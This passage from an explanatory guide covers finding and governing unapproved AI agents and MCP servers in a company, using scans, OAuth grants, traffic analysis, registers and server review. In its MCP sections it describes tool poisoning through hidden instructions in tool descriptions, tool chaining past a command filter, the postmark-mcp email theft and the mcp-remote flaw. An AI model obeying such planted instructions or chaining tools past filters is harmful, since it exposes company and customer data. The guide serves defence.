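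- Agent Detector found two of the agents in only three of the five runs. When Canale and Soulis repeated the whole test with administrator rights, it found 11 of the 12.
- They corrected the program after seeing earlier results. One version had flagged the script with the inherited setting, and the next had missed all four agents whose providers used content-delivery networks. Those five cases were no longer an independent test of the final version.
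- Every scan took place within seconds of an agent's start, when the evidence is freshest.
- Some detections showed only that a process was talking to a model. The scans found a shell for ten agents and an automated browser for another, but the twelfth detection depended on the connection alone.

Canale and Soulis checked nine entries for the real AI tools on the laptop, and Agent Detector's results matched a separate inventory in all nine. A scan took about 0.15 seconds, so running it every hour would use negligible computing time.

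### What the scans miss

Canale and Soulis also tested three cases they expected to be difficult, and Agent Detector missed all of them. One agent ran for five seconds and ended before the scan. Another ran inside WSL 2, a Linux virtual machine that comes with Windows, and Windows' own lists of processes and connections don't include those inside it. The third reached its model through a relay that was not in the catalogue.

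The two behavioural rules flagged the agent with the unknown relay, but they would also have flagged its twin. Continuous telemetry would help detect the five-second agent. For virtual machines and unknown relays, a company needs controls elsewhere, such as limits on virtualisation software and checks on network traffic.

**Expiring name records.** Windows keeps the result of a name lookup for only a few minutes, but a connection can stay open for hours. Canale and Soulis ran an agent three times with each of four providers that use content-delivery networks, and scanned each run every 15 seconds for six minutes. The agents stayed connected throughout all 12 runs, but Agent Detector could not identify any of the connections after 295 seconds. For OpenAI's service, whose records last at most a minute, it identified the connection for 55 seconds in the first trial, ten seconds in the second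 and not at all in the third. Overall, 168 of 288 scans identified the connection.

An hourly scan will therefore usually miss an agent that keeps one such connection open all day. The sales-operations agent restarts every hour and probably looks up its provider each time, so it would be identifiable for the first few minutes of each run.

**Intermittent agents.** One of the 12 agents called its model every ten seconds and closed the connection five seconds after each call. In a separate experiment, Canale and Soulis scanned this agent 40 times at random intervals and detected it in 15 scans, or 37.5%. If eight scans are independent, the chance that all of them miss it is:

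(1 − 0.375)⁸ = 0.625⁸ ≈ 0.023

The chance that eight hourly scans would all miss the agent is about 2%, so a working day of scans would very probably find it. But this estimate comes from only 40 scans, and the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 23% to 54%, which would put the chance of eight misses between 12% and 0.2%. The agent also used Anthropic's service, which has reserved addresses. With most other providers, a scan would need to find a connection and a shell together, and only four of the 40 scans did. At that rate, eight scans would all miss the agent 43% of the time.

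The 2% figure also holds only if the agent works all day. Suppose the sales-operations agent works for three minutes in every hour. A scan at a random time has a 5% chance of happening while the agent is running and, at the same detection rate, a 1.9% chance of finding it. Eight scans would all miss it 86% of the time, and a week of hourly scans (168) would all miss it about 4% of the time.

Even a year of scans may miss the agent if they are not at random times. The agent and the detector both run every hour, so if one starts on the hour and the other at twenty past, they will never coincide. The main test had a similar problem because the intermittent agent and the scans both followed regular schedules. Agent Detector found this agent in three of the five runs with ordinary rights and in none of the five with administrator rights. Detection depended on whether the third scan began before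 the agent closed its connection, about 26 seconds into the run, and not on the rights. Varying the time of each scan would prevent such repeated misses.

Any detector that uses a catalogue of products and services needs constant updates. An early version of Agent Detector's catalogue lacked one of Anthropic's address ranges and treated a particular folder as a sign of GitHub's command-line agent, although GitHub's editor extension had begun to use the same folder. OpenClaw, a personal agent that can run commands and read files, appeared after Canale and Soulis had designed the catalogue.

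### Inform or block

When Agent Detector finds an unapproved agent with at least medium confidence, it opens a window on the user's screen that names the tools and links to the company's AI policy. The user has to tick a box before closing the window. The agent keeps running, but the notice comes back after every scan that still finds it, so ticking the box doesn't count as permission. A log records which version of the text the user accepted, but any program running under the same account could write that entry, so it doesn't prove that a person read the text.

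Canale and Soulis chose to inform staff because most people who use unapproved agents mean well and may not know that a policy exists. They also argue that a company that blocks agents too early will push staff towards personal devices, which it can't monitor. They cite a model by Bello and Hastings in which banning unapproved AI left nearly as much risk as the baseline approach, though this result rests on assumed values, not observations of real companies.

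Nobody would see a notice about the sales-operations agent that appeared at 3 a.m. Agent Detector also scans two minutes after each login, but the home-made agent leaves no history, so the employee would get a notice only if the agent were running then. The IT department could still see what was detected overnight if it collects the scan results centrally. Frequent notices also lose their effect, and Canale and Soulis acknowledge that repeating them every hour may be too much.

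Blocking works best against named products. In May 2026, Microsoft offered some customers policies that block common ways of running OpenClaw (Microsoft, 2026). A newer feature, still in preview in November according to Digital Matters, marks any computer with an unapproved agent as non-compliant. Neither helps much against a home-made script, because blocking Python would also stop other work that depends on it, such as the finance team's.

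Defender can also block a single action and leave the agent running. For supported agents, it inspects user requests, tool calls and tool results for signs of prompt injection. Microsoft says administrators can use an audit mode to check the accuracy of detections before they turn on blocking. The protection is now generally available on Windows, according to Microsoft.

Whether to block an agent or just notify its user depends on how reliable the evidence is and what the agent can reach. Automatic blocking based on either behavioural rule would have stopped an ordinary npm installation, whereas a mistaken notice takes a minute of the user's time. A notice is enough for a coding agent that works on test data. The sales-operations agent can change every customer record, so IT staff should call the employee the same day and be ready to revoke the key.

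### Staff privacy

Checking every computer each hour is a form of staff monitoring, even if the program looks only for software. Agent Detector records the name of an API-key variable but not the key, and only the host name from a model's web address. It does not read prompts, conversations or documents. But its hourly findings still build up a record of when each person works with an agent, so a company needs to decide how long to keep the findings and who may search them.

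GitGuardian's documentation page *Agent and MCP inventory* describes a commercial tool that reads configuration files on the computer and sends out only a summary. The summary includes the email address of each AI subscription, which helps an employer tell personal accounts from company ones. If the tool finds a password or key, it reports a scrambled fingerprint of it. An experimental option also sends raw records of agents' activity to GitGuardian.

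Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, Canale and Soulis expect most private employers to rely on their legitimate interest in securing their systems. Consent is a poor basis because employees can rarely refuse freely, so the ticked box shows only that the company informed them. The employer must collect no more than it needs and tell staff about the monitoring. Canale and Soulis advise companies to assume that they also need a formal impact assessment. French law also requires a company with at least 50 employees to consult its works council before introducing such monitoring. This requirement would apply to the invented company if it were in France.

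Canale and Soulis suggest running the scans without pop-up notices at first, to measure false alarms before the program interrupts anyone. They quote Microsoft's deployment guidance on Defender's scans: "end users are not notified or affected". A company can leave out the pop-ups, but where the GDPR applies, it still has to tell its staff about the scans.

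## Finding agents' connections in cloud services and on the network

A scan of staff computers won't find an agent that runs entirely in a supplier's cloud. But to work for the company, the agent has to sign in to the company's mailboxes, files or databases, and those services keep lists of what is allowed to use them. Source code, traffic logs and scans of the company's internet addresses provide further evidence.

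### OAuth grants

When an employee lets an application use her mailbox, the mail provider records an OAuth grant. An administrator can usually list the grants of all staff, with the application's name, the user and the scopes. Some services also show when the application last used the grant or when it expires. If the list omits the last use, the service's access log may show it.

The identity provider's list is the easiest to get, but it covers only the grants the provider handles. A customer database often has its own authorization server. If an employee signs in to the database through the identity provider and then connects a third-party tool, the identity provider records her sign-in, but only the database records the grant. Drift's customers, for example, would have had to look in Salesforce to see what Drift could access there. The IT department therefore needs an administrator or auditor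 role in every important service.

Nudge Security's *AI agent governance* (2026), a guide from a company that sells discovery software, advises looking for grants that can write to email, calendars and documents. This is a sensible first filter, but it would also include ordinary mail-merge add-ons, which need to send mail, and miss agents with read-only access, which can still pass customer details to a model provider. A grant doesn't show whether the application contains a language model. The sales-operations agent would appear under whatever name the employee typed when she registered her script with the mail provider, such as "Test app".

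### Ranking ten grants

A company of 1,000 people may have thousands of grants, so it needs an order in which to check them. Nudge Security suggests starting with agents that can change production systems or reach a lot of data. The invented company could use a simple points system:

- **Scope:** 0 points for sign-in only, 1 for reading a calendar, 2 for reading one mailbox or customer records, and 3 for sending mail, changing records or reading everyone's mail.
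- **Idle time:** 1 point if nothing has used the grant for 90 days.
- **Expiry:** 1 point if the grant has no fixed end date.
- **Owner:** 2 points if the owner has left or nobody knows who it is.

The table applies this to ten grants from the mail provider, the identity provider and the customer database. If two grants have the same total, the one with the broader scope comes first.

| Application | Owner | Scope | Last used | Fixed end date | Points |
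|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-migration tool | Unknown (shared administrator account) | Change all customer records | 300 days ago | No | 7 |
| Sales-lead tool | Salesperson who left in March | Change customer records | 2 days ago | No | 6 |
| Mail-merge add-on | Marketing employee | Send mail | 400 days ago | No | 5 |
| Reporting script | Contractor who has left | Read customer records | 120 days ago | Yes | 5 |
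| "Test app" | Sales-operations employee | Read and send mail | Within the hour | No | 4 |
| Mail backup | IT department | Read all mailboxes | Today | Yes | 3 |
| Meeting note-taker | Sales director | Read calendar and mailbox | Today | No | 3 |
| Calendar widget | Receptionist | Read calendar | 5 days ago | No | 2 |
| Survey tool | HR employee | Sign-in only | 500 days ago | No | 2 |
| Expenses app | Finance manager | Sign-in only | Yesterday | No | 1 |

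IT staff can revoke the data-migration tool's grant at once, because it has been idle for 300 days and revoking it is unlikely to interrupt anyone's work. But they should look at the sales-lead tool first, even though it has fewer points. Something used that grant two days ago, months after its owner left. It may be an intruder or an automation that her colleagues still rely on. The grant still works because IT disabled her main account but not her separate account in the customer database.

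The sales-operations agent ranks only fifth because the list of grants doesn't include its other credential, an API key that can change every customer record. Once IT staff link that key to the agent's grant, the agent belongs near the top.

### Service accounts and API keys

Services usually list API keys and service accounts separately from OAuth grants. Here also, only an administrator can see the full list. An entry typically shows a name, the permissions and the creation date. In the invented company's customer database, the entry would show a key with full write access and no expiry date.

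The access log can help identify the program that uses a key. If the log shows a request at 3 a.m. from the office's internet address, the program probably runs in the office. The company's network records may then show which computer connected to the database at that time. Identifying the program is harder when several scripts share a key, because the log mixes their activity. Revoking a shared key also stops every script that uses it.

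Nudge Security recommends adding a review of departing employees' OAuth grants and API keys to the offboarding checklist. If the company still needs an agent, it can assign a new owner or move the agent to a service account.

### Agents inside business platforms

Employees can also build agents inside software the company has already approved. Nudge Security's examples are Agentforce in Salesforce, Microsoft's Copilot Studio and the Breeze agents in HubSpot, a sales and marketing platform. These agents run on the supplier's machines and may use only data already there, so a laptop scan and a list of outside applications may both miss them.

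Platforms such as Agentforce and Copilot Studio each keep a registry of the agents that customers create. Reading it requires administrator rights on that platform, and in many companies the administrator works in sales or marketing, not IT. Each registry covers only its own platform.

Agents are harder to spot in workflow tools such as Zapier, Make and n8n, which pass data between services in response to events. A workflow that sends each new email to a language model and then updates a customer record does much the same job as an agent. The tool may list it among hundreds of ordinary workflows, so IT staff have to search for workflows with a step that calls a model.

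### Secrets in code and configuration

Secret scanners search code repositories, build settings and configuration files for text in the format of a known key. A match usually identifies the service, and the repository's history shows who added the key. The scanner needs to read every repository, including old versions, because a key deleted from the current version remains in the history. It may also match an example key or one that no longer works, so someone has to check with the issuing service whether the key is valid.

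A repository scan would miss the sales-operations agent, whose script exists only on the workstation, and keys that staff paste into support tickets or customer notes. The Drift attackers searched the stolen customer data for such credentials, and a company can run the same search on its own data before an attacker does.

Keys can also end up on a public website. The SANS Internet Storm Center, which tracks attacks on the internet, advises companies to check that their web servers don't publish agents' configuration folders, such as those of Claude Code and Cursor. A developer can accidentally publish these folders by uploading a whole project folder without noticing the hidden folders inside it.

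### Traffic logs

Many companies route staff web traffic through a proxy, which records the sites that each computer contacts. Discovery software compares those records with a catalogue of known applications. Canale and Soulis give the example of Microsoft Defender for Cloud Apps, whose catalogue has more than 31,000 applications, with categories for model providers and MCP servers. According to Microsoft's documentation, the software "can't discover apps that aren't in the catalog". An agent that reaches its model through a relay that isn't in the catalogue will therefore not appear in the results, even though the proxy's log contains all its connections.

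The proxy's log also doesn't show which program opened a connection, and laptops outside the office don't appear in it unless they run the proxy's software.

Encryption is also hiding more of the evidence. When a computer opens an encrypted connection, its first message normally contains the server's name unencrypted, so a network monitor can record it. A newer standard, Encrypted Client Hello, encrypts that name too. The monitor may still be able to work out the destination from the computer's name lookups or the server's address. A proxy that decrypts staff traffic avoids this problem and can read tool calls, but it reads everything else that staff send through it.

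The times in the log may be more useful than the names for finding the sales-operations agent. Her workstation contacts a model provider every hour, including at 3 a.m., so an analyst could search for computers that contact any model provider at regular intervals outside working hours. This search would find the agent even if the company has approved the provider for other staff, but it would also find legitimate overnight jobs.

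### Identifying agents from encrypted traffic

Encryption doesn't hide the size or timing of messages, so researchers can record many of an agent's exchanges and train a classifier to recognise the pattern.

*Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) describes one such method, AgentPrint. The researchers first ask each agent to write queries that suit its abilities, such as summarising a video or building a website, because general questions produce less distinctive traffic. They then divide the recorded traffic into short, equal time slices and identify the agent from each slice's features.

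AgentPrint is the method behind the score of 0.866 that Canale and Soulis cite. The measure, called F1, combines precision (the share of identifications that are correct) and recall (the share of cases that the method finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If precision and recall are equal, a score of 0.866 means about 13% of identifications are wrong and the method misses about 13% of cases. Canale and Soulis also cite a large benchmark in which a classifier identified the underlying model with 97.7% balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates for each model.

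Even 97.7% accuracy could be too low for everyday monitoring, because agents account for a small share of a company's traffic. Suppose a detector correctly classifies 97.7% of agents' connections and 97.7% of all others. If the company makes a million connections a day and agents make 1,000 of them, the detector finds 977 of those but also raises about 23,000 false alarms, so only about 4% of its alerts are correct. The benchmark tested a different task, distinguishing between models, so this calculation shows only how much accuracy monitoring requires.

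These methods also cannot identify the process or the user. Only the computer's operating system has that information, so an analyst has to match the result with records from the computer. The classifier also needs training examples for each agent, and nobody has collected any for a script that one employee wrote.

Newer research tries to infer what an agent is doing as well. *ANT* (2026), a dataset of traffic recorded on the user's side, includes a question-answering task in which Claude Code used a DeepSeek model. Bursts of traffic appeared near the start of each new type of action. Inferring an agent's actions could help an auditor, but it also makes the monitoring more intrusive. The AgentPrint research presents its method as an attack in which an eavesdropper learns private facts about people from the agents they use.

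### MCP servers and Agent Cards on the internet

A company can also send each of its internet addresses, from outside its network, the message an MCP client uses to open a session and check whether the reply follows the protocol. It can request the Agent Card at the fixed path on each of its web domains. A public card is normal, but the agent behind it should not accept tasks from callers who haven't signed in.

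These checks need a complete list of the company's addresses and domains, which few companies have. Padilla (2026) points out in *Exposed by Design* that developers often put MCP servers on hosting platforms such as Vercel or Hugging Face Spaces. The server's address is then under the platform's domain, not the company's. The checks would also miss the sales-operations agent. Its local MCP server is not on the network, and an agent that only sends tasks to others doesn't need a card.

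Several research teams have run similar scans across the whole internet. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* reports the largest count here. Censys, which scans the internet continuously, found 12,520 MCP services on 28 April 2026, four days after it began looking for them, and more than 21,000 by 6 May. It counted services, not computers, and one address had 177.

For *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 28,715 possible server addresses from FOFA and Shodan, search engines that index internet-connected devices. They sent each address an MCP handshake and confirmed 7,973 live servers. They checked 100 by hand and found that one was not a real MCP server. The newest figure is from Aleinikov's *MCP Server Security Best Practices & OAuth Guide (2026 Data)* (2026), which uses data from AllMCPs. Goldberg's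 *Exposing the Unseen* reports a smaller search with Shodan.

| Source | Date | Servers found | Share without authentication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldberg | Undated | 1,862 | All 119 that the team checked by hand listed their tools to anyone |
| Zhou and colleagues | May 2026 | 7,973 | 40.55% |
| Padilla | July 2026 | 640 | 91.8% of the 414 tested lacked OAuth |
| Aleinikov | December 2026 | 8,774 | 53% |

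Padilla's 91.8% counts servers without OAuth, which may still require an API key, so it is not comparable with the other figures. In Zhou and colleagues' sample, 29% of servers used a key or another fixed token, so about 70% lacked OAuth but only 40.55% had no authentication. The 40.55% and 53% figures come from different collections of servers, so the difference between them doesn't show that practice got worse during 2026. Together, these two figures suggest that roughly half of the MCP servers visible on the internet accept calls from anyone.

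Many of those servers are harmless. A server that reports the weather may not need a password, and most of the open servers that Zhou and colleagues sampled were tests or demonstrations. But one, which a company had meant for internal use, gave anyone who connected access to more than 5,000 customer records, including names, phone numbers and home or business addresses. The invented company could make the same mistake if the sales-operations employee moved her local database server to a cloud machine so that her colleagues could use it.

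Censys also found about 90 servers that advertised tools with names such as "run_command". It read the lists of tools but didn't call any, so it doesn't know how many would have worked. One server that appeared to publish a company's API keys was probably a decoy to lure attackers.

An annual check would miss many exposed servers because they come and go quickly. Of the 464 servers that Padilla confirmed in one scan, 41.6% had disappeared about three days later. The SANS Internet Storm Center suggests also searching web server logs for requests to the usual MCP paths. If a company runs no MCP server, such requests come from outsiders looking for one.

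There is much less data on A2A. FoxxeLabs' *2 Million Hosts Exposed* attributes a count of 285 exposed A2A systems to TrendAI, a security company. The count appears to date from late 2025, before A2A's first stable version, so it is a poor guide to the number today.

### The OpenClaw exposures

OpenClaw shows how quickly agents with stored credentials can appear on the internet. People install this personal agent on their own computer or a rented server, connect it to services such as Gmail, Slack and GitHub, and send it instructions through a chat app. It also has a browser-based control panel.

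The first version with the panel came out on 5 January 2026. Censys found two exposed panels six days later and 85,478 by 7 April (Pogorelec, 2026, *The internet's attack surface moves at very different speeds*). By July, its count had fallen by more than a third, to just over 54,000 (Sabin, 2026, *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks*).

Two teams measured the first surge directly. *OpenClaw in the Wild* reports that Censys found 21,639 web pages with the panel's title on 31 January. In *OpenClaw (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, Cruz reports that the security company Bitsight scanned OpenClaw's default port daily and found more than 30,000 distinct installations between 27 January and 8 February. Bitsight's total includes installations that were online for only part of that time, so it isn't a count for any single day.

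By default, only the computer that runs OpenClaw can open the panel. Cruz explains how users who wanted to reach it from elsewhere removed that protection:

- Some changed a setting so that OpenClaw accepted connections from other machines, then turned off a check on which device was connecting. OpenClaw still required a password or token, but it accepted a single letter.
- Others put a second program in front of OpenClaw to forward requests from the internet. To OpenClaw, those requests appeared to come from its own computer, so it could let anyone in without a password.

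Censys found that most of the exposed panels still required a token. But versions from before the end of January could run without authentication, and Cruz found that people were still installing them. Cruz also quotes researchers who set up a decoy on OpenClaw's port and received the first probes within minutes. The more skilled attackers ignored the language model and tried to run commands directly.

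The panels were valuable to attackers because of the credentials behind them. *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* (2026), by the security company Hunt.io, found that the panels stored API credentials for several AI services. SiliconANGLE (2026), summarising research by SecurityScorecard, adds that an intruder who took over the computer could also get OAuth tokens, keys for logging in to other machines, browser sessions and messaging accounts. If a mailbox was connected, the intruder could read the owner's email and send messages in the owner's name. None of these scans shows how many credentials attackers stole.

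Bitsight traced some installations to organisations in healthcare, finance and government, but many ran on cheap rented servers. If an employee of the invented company ran OpenClaw on such a server, the company would not find it by scanning its laptops or internet addresses. But if she had connected her work mailbox through OAuth, the mail provider would list the grant.

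## Registering agents and approving MCP servers

After the searches, the invented company has a list of scripts, OAuth grants and API keys, several of which may belong to one agent. The IT department has to decide which agents may keep running and on what terms. It records each decision in an agent register, which lists every agent in the organisation with its owner, credentials, connections and status.

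### A register entry

The entry for the sales-operations agent could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Agent and location | Python script on the sales-operations workstation; a scheduler starts it every hour |
| Owner | The sales-operations employee, with her manager as deputy |
| Purpose | Prepare quotes for customers |
| Model | The provider, the model's name and the account that pays for it |
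| Credentials | A mail refresh token (grant name "Test app") and a customer-database API key (reference number only) |
| Scopes | Read and send mail; read and change every customer record |
| MCP servers | The mail provider's remote server; the local database server, with its exact version |
| Agents it may call | The supplier's quoting agent |
| Status and review date | Restricted; next review in three months, or sooner if the owner, scopes or servers change |
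| Off switch | Revoke the mail grant, revoke the API key and delete the scheduled job, with the name of a person who can do each |

The entry identifies the credentials but doesn't contain them, because a register of working keys would be an obvious target for attackers. The grant name and reference number also let the IT department compare the register with the services' own lists every night. If a new grant or key has no entry, someone should find out what uses it.

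All three parts of the off switch are necessary. If IT staff only delete the scheduled job, both credentials still work for anyone who has a copy. If they only revoke the mail grant, the script can still change customer records.

The company can't register every automation, because with Canale and Soulis's illustrative values it would eventually have 10,000 of them. A workable rule is to register any agent that stores a credential for company data or can change something in another system. A script that renames files on one laptop wouldn't need an entry.

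### Approve, restrict, replace or retire

The examples in this table come from the company's ten OAuth grants. The same grounds apply whether the application is an agent or ordinary software.

| Decision | Grounds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | It has an owner, and its access matches its purpose | The mail backup, which has to read every mailbox |
| Restrict | The work is useful but needs less access | The sales-operations agent |
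| Replace | An approved product can do the same work more safely | The sales director's meeting note-taker, if the company already pays for another |
| Retire | Nobody uses it, or nobody will take responsibility for it | The data-migration tool, idle for 300 days |

The sales-lead tool is a harder case because its owner left in March but something still uses it. IT staff could give the sales team two weeks to name a new owner, then retire the tool if nobody comes forward.

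For the sales-operations agent, the main restriction is a new API key that can read the customer details needed for a quote but can't change any records. If the mail provider offers a suitable scope, the agent could also save its quotes as drafts for the employee to send in the morning. Customers would wait longer for a quote, but the agent could no longer email strangers at 3 a.m. IT staff also have to revoke the old key and the old mail grant, or the agent will keep its full access regardless of what is recorded in the register.

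These limits would stop a fraudulent email from changing a customer's discount in the database. The model could still put the false discount in a draft quote, and the employee would have to notice it.

### Who publishes a server

Approving an agent includes approving its MCP servers. The reviewer first needs to know who publishes each one. This is easy for the mail server because the mail provider's documentation gives the server's address.

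A package's name is poor evidence that it is official. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Errico, Ngiam and Sojan, 2025) describes two packages with official-looking names, "slack-mcp-server" and "slack-mcp-server-v2", that were on the main public index of Python packages in 2025, when Slack had no official MCP server.

The official MCP registry, a public catalogue, helps only a little. Publishers must prove that they own a GitHub repository or web domain, so an entry tied to the mail provider's domain must come from someone who controls that domain. But Errico and colleagues found that the registry required no code review, security audit or malware scan. ChatGPT Plugins, an earlier way to connect a model to outside services, was stricter. Li and colleagues note that every plugin went through automated and human checks before publication.

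A registry entry doesn't even show that a server works. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (Afsar, 2026) reports that the official registry had 24,135 servers in August 2026, about 7,600 more than 39 days earlier. Afsar drew 400 at random from those that run locally as npm packages and tried to start each one once. Only 195 completed the opening exchange of messages, another 53 needed credentials, and nearly all the rest failed to start.

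The working servers offered 2,766 tools, and 58.8% of them had no safety annotations, which are optional labels that mark a tool as, for example, read-only or destructive. Publishers write these labels themselves. As Ahmed and Abbas (2026) point out in *Labels Are Not Endpoints*, under the MCP specification, clients are not to trust the labels unless they come from a trusted server.

Errico and colleagues suggest that companies keep a private registry of the MCP servers their staff may use. The registry can hold the exact version that a reviewer examined, but it is only as reliable as the review. It also doesn't stop an employee from connecting to an unlisted server. Preventing that requires enforcement at run time, for example by a gateway.

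### What the code does

The reviewer then reads the server's code to see which files it opens, which commands it runs, which addresses it contacts and what it does with credentials. The employee's local database server is probably short enough to read in an afternoon. The company can't see the code for the mail provider's remote server, so it has to rely on the provider's reputation and contract.

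Tools that are safe alone can be dangerous together. *Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li et al., 2026) describes a server with one tool that writes files and another that runs commands. The second tool rejects any command that contains a forbidden word, such as "rm", which deletes files. An attacker can get around this by using the first tool to write the forbidden command into a script and the second to run the script, because the second tool checks only the command that starts the script. The researchers confirmed 19 such chains of tools on nine of the 100 servers they sampled. When they ran only the last tool in each chain, none of the 19 attacks worked.

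That study looked for chains within a single server, but an agent can also combine tools from several. Errico and colleagues call it a "lethal trifecta" when an agent can read private data, receives text from outsiders and can send information out. The sales-operations agent meets all three conditions because it can read private data through its database server, receives outside text in its mailbox, and can send email and message the supplier. Saving quotes as drafts would stop it from sending data by email, but it could still send data to the supplier's agent.

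### Instructions hidden in a tool's description

Tool poisoning means hiding instructions for the model in a tool's description. The hidden text can affect the model even if the model never uses that tool.

Suppose the employee adds a currency converter whose description ends with an instruction for the model to attach the customer list to its next email. The model may then fetch the list with the database tool and send it with the mail tool. The converter's code is harmless, and the logs contain only calls to tools the company approved.

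A reviewer therefore has to read all the text the server sends to the model, including the descriptions of each tool's inputs. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) notes that these descriptions can contain any text and that the protocol doesn't validate them.

The success rate of poisoning is hard to estimate, partly because tests can miscount attacks. Ahmed and Abbas re-examined their own experiment, in which one poisoned description told the model to "always forward the full content to the outbox". Their grading program could label a run a successful attack only if the tool information was poisoned, so it counted the same behaviour as harmless in a clean run. It had wrongly labelled 58 authorised, harmless results as attacks or attempted attacks. After the correction, the 180 distinct requests to four small open models included three transfers of protected data and one unauthorised attempt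 to forward information. These results are too few to estimate a success rate, especially for today's larger models.

### The postmark-mcp theft

A server can also turn harmful after approval, as happened with postmark-mcp, an npm package that let agents send email through the delivery service Postmark. The security company Koi found that the developer had copied code from Postmark's official repository and published it under the same name. The first 15 versions worked as described, but version 1.0.16 added one line that sent a blind copy of every email to the developer's server.

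The harmful version came out on 17 September 2025, according to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package*. A public database of malicious packages listed it nine days later (OSV, *MAL-2025-47604*, 2025). The developer deleted the package from npm after Koi asked for an explanation, but installed copies kept working.

The number of victims is unknown. Koi, which sells a product that detects such packages, guessed that about 300 organisations were sending 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day through the package. It based this on 1,500 downloads a week and assumed that 20% were in active use. ThaiCERT reports just over 1,643 downloads in total before the package was removed. If that is right, there can't have been many weeks with 1,500 downloads, and the estimate of 300 organisations may be too high.

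Checking the publisher could have kept the package out. Postmark says it had nothing to do with the package and had never published its MCP server on npm. A company that missed this but stayed on version 1.0.15 would have avoided the theft. Rereading the tool descriptions would probably not have helped, because Koi found that the update changed only the line that copied the emails.

### The flaw in mcp-remote

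A review also has to cover the software that connects an agent to its servers. The program mcp-remote lets applications that support only local MCP servers use remote ones. In 2025, researchers disclosed a flaw in it, CVE-2025-6514, that let a malicious server run commands on the user's computer.

Shen and colleagues explain that the attack used the sign-in process. When a client connects, it asks the server where the user should sign in, and the server's reply includes a web address. A malicious server could send a specially written address that made mcp-remote run a command. The attack didn't require the model to choose a tool, so even a perfect review of the tool descriptions wouldn't have stopped it.

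Errico and colleagues report that the program was downloaded more than 437,000 times, which shows how widely it had spread but not how many computers were attacked. Because of the flaw, even connecting to an unknown server to read its tool list can be dangerous. A reviewer should connect from an isolated machine that holds no company credentials.

### Fixed versions and fresh reviews

Postmark-mcp is a good argument for pinning each approved server to a specific version, so that updates can't install automatically. The drawback is that a company that had pinned a vulnerable version of mcp-remote would have kept the flaw until someone approved the repair. Security updates therefore need a quick review, in which someone reads only the lines that changed.

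A company can't keep a remote server on one version, because the operator controls the server. But it can save a cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint) of the tool list it approved and compare that with a hash of the current list at each connection. If the hash changes, the agent shouldn't use the new or altered tools until someone has reviewed them.

*Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) offers a rough guide to how many reviews this would cause. Bharti followed the official registry for 89 days and found that within 30 days, 11.9% of entries had changed in some way and 3.3% had a new description. At the 11.9% rate, a company with 40 approved servers would see about five changed entries a month. The guide is only rough because a registry description is a summary of at most 100 characters, and Bharti didn't observe the servers' tool lists.

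Bharti recommends checking a server's description whenever its hash changes and rechecking the whole catalogue periodically. In Bharti's simulation, rechecking only the 5% of servers with the most past changes caught about 20% of the later description changes among servers already in the registry.

A hash can't reveal a change in what a tool does. *ProbeID* (2026) describes a method that sends a tool the same test requests at intervals and compares the answers. Across 16 servers, seven tools began to answer differently even though no server's version number had changed. Some differences were harmless, such as a new reading from a tool that reports current conditions. In a separate test with tools that turned harmful, blocking tools whose answers had changed cut the share of corrupted calls from 6.3% to 1.7%. The method needs enough test requests to work. It let through four of the seven changes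 on the 16 servers, and for three of those it had only one recorded request to compare.

### What scanners catch

Few companies can read the code of every server, so many will want an automatic scanner. The paper *VIPER-MCP* (2026) introduces a scanner of that name and compares it with two others on 130 servers with known flaws and 130 that experts had judged free of such flaws.

| Scanner | Flawed servers detected | Harmless servers flagged |
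|---|---|---|
| Cisco MCP Scanner | 26.9% | 24.6% |
| MCPSafetyScanner | 36.2% | 43.1% |
| VIPER-MCP | 92.3% | 0% |

Cisco's scanner flagged harmless servers at about the same rate as flawed ones, so an alert barely changed the odds that a server had a flaw. Suppose 100 of 1,000 servers have a flaw. At the rates in the first row, the scanner would flag 27 of those and 221 of the others. About 10.8% of the flagged servers would have a flaw, compared with 10% of all servers and 9.7% of those that passed. MCPSafetyScanner did worse, flagging harmless servers at a higher rate than flawed ones.

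The test is somewhat unfair to Cisco's scanner, because it checked the servers' tool descriptions and the flaws were in their code. But many reviewers would assume that a clean result covers the code too.

VIPER-MCP's own score also needs adjusting downward, because it had originally discovered the flaws in 67 of the 130 vulnerable servers. Even if all ten of its misses were among the other 63, it still found 53 of those, or 84%.

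Zha and colleagues checked the alerts for their sample of 100 servers and confirmed 27 of 141 from Semgrep, a general code scanner, and 70 of 191 from Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard. Their own scanner, SCAN-MCP, did best, with 124 of 150 alerts (83%) confirmed. Cisco's scanner, this time in a mode that reads code, raised two alerts, both false. According to Afsar, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking MCP Security* that fewer than half of a sample of scanner alerts survived manual checks.

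SCAN-MCP, the best scanner in that comparison, still missed many real flaws, including 43 that AI-Infra-Guard found. When Zha and colleagues turned off SCAN-MCP's filters, it found 44 more real flaws, but the number of alerts rose from 150 to 519 and only a third were correct.

A scanner can therefore help a reviewer decide which code to read first, but a clean scan isn't a good reason to approve a server. Real flaws are common enough to matter. Padilla tested 414 live servers and verified 68 flaws by hand, though some servers may have had more than one.

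### Which threats existing defences cover

*MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 defences, including scanners, gateways and monitors, with a list of 49 attacks. The defences were a mix of products and research systems. The paper counted an attack as covered if a defence's design should let it detect, block or limit that attack.

| Attack | Defences that cover it, of 13 |
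|---|---|
| Tool poisoning | 11 |
| The mcp-remote flaw | 2 |
| Interception of traffic between client and server | 1 |
| Poisoned messages between agents | 0 |

These counts are based on designs rather than tests, and the two can give very different results. Rostamzadeh and colleagues credit the scanner mcp-scan with covering tool poisoning and malicious tools. But *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) had earlier reported that the scanner detected only four of 120 purpose-built malicious servers. All four had poisoned descriptions, while many of the others used different kinds of attack.

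The zero for messages between agents matters for the sales-operations agent because it exchanges messages with a supplier's agent. An MCP review doesn't cover the supplier's agent, whose Agent Card can contain false claims.

### What NIST and OWASP ask for

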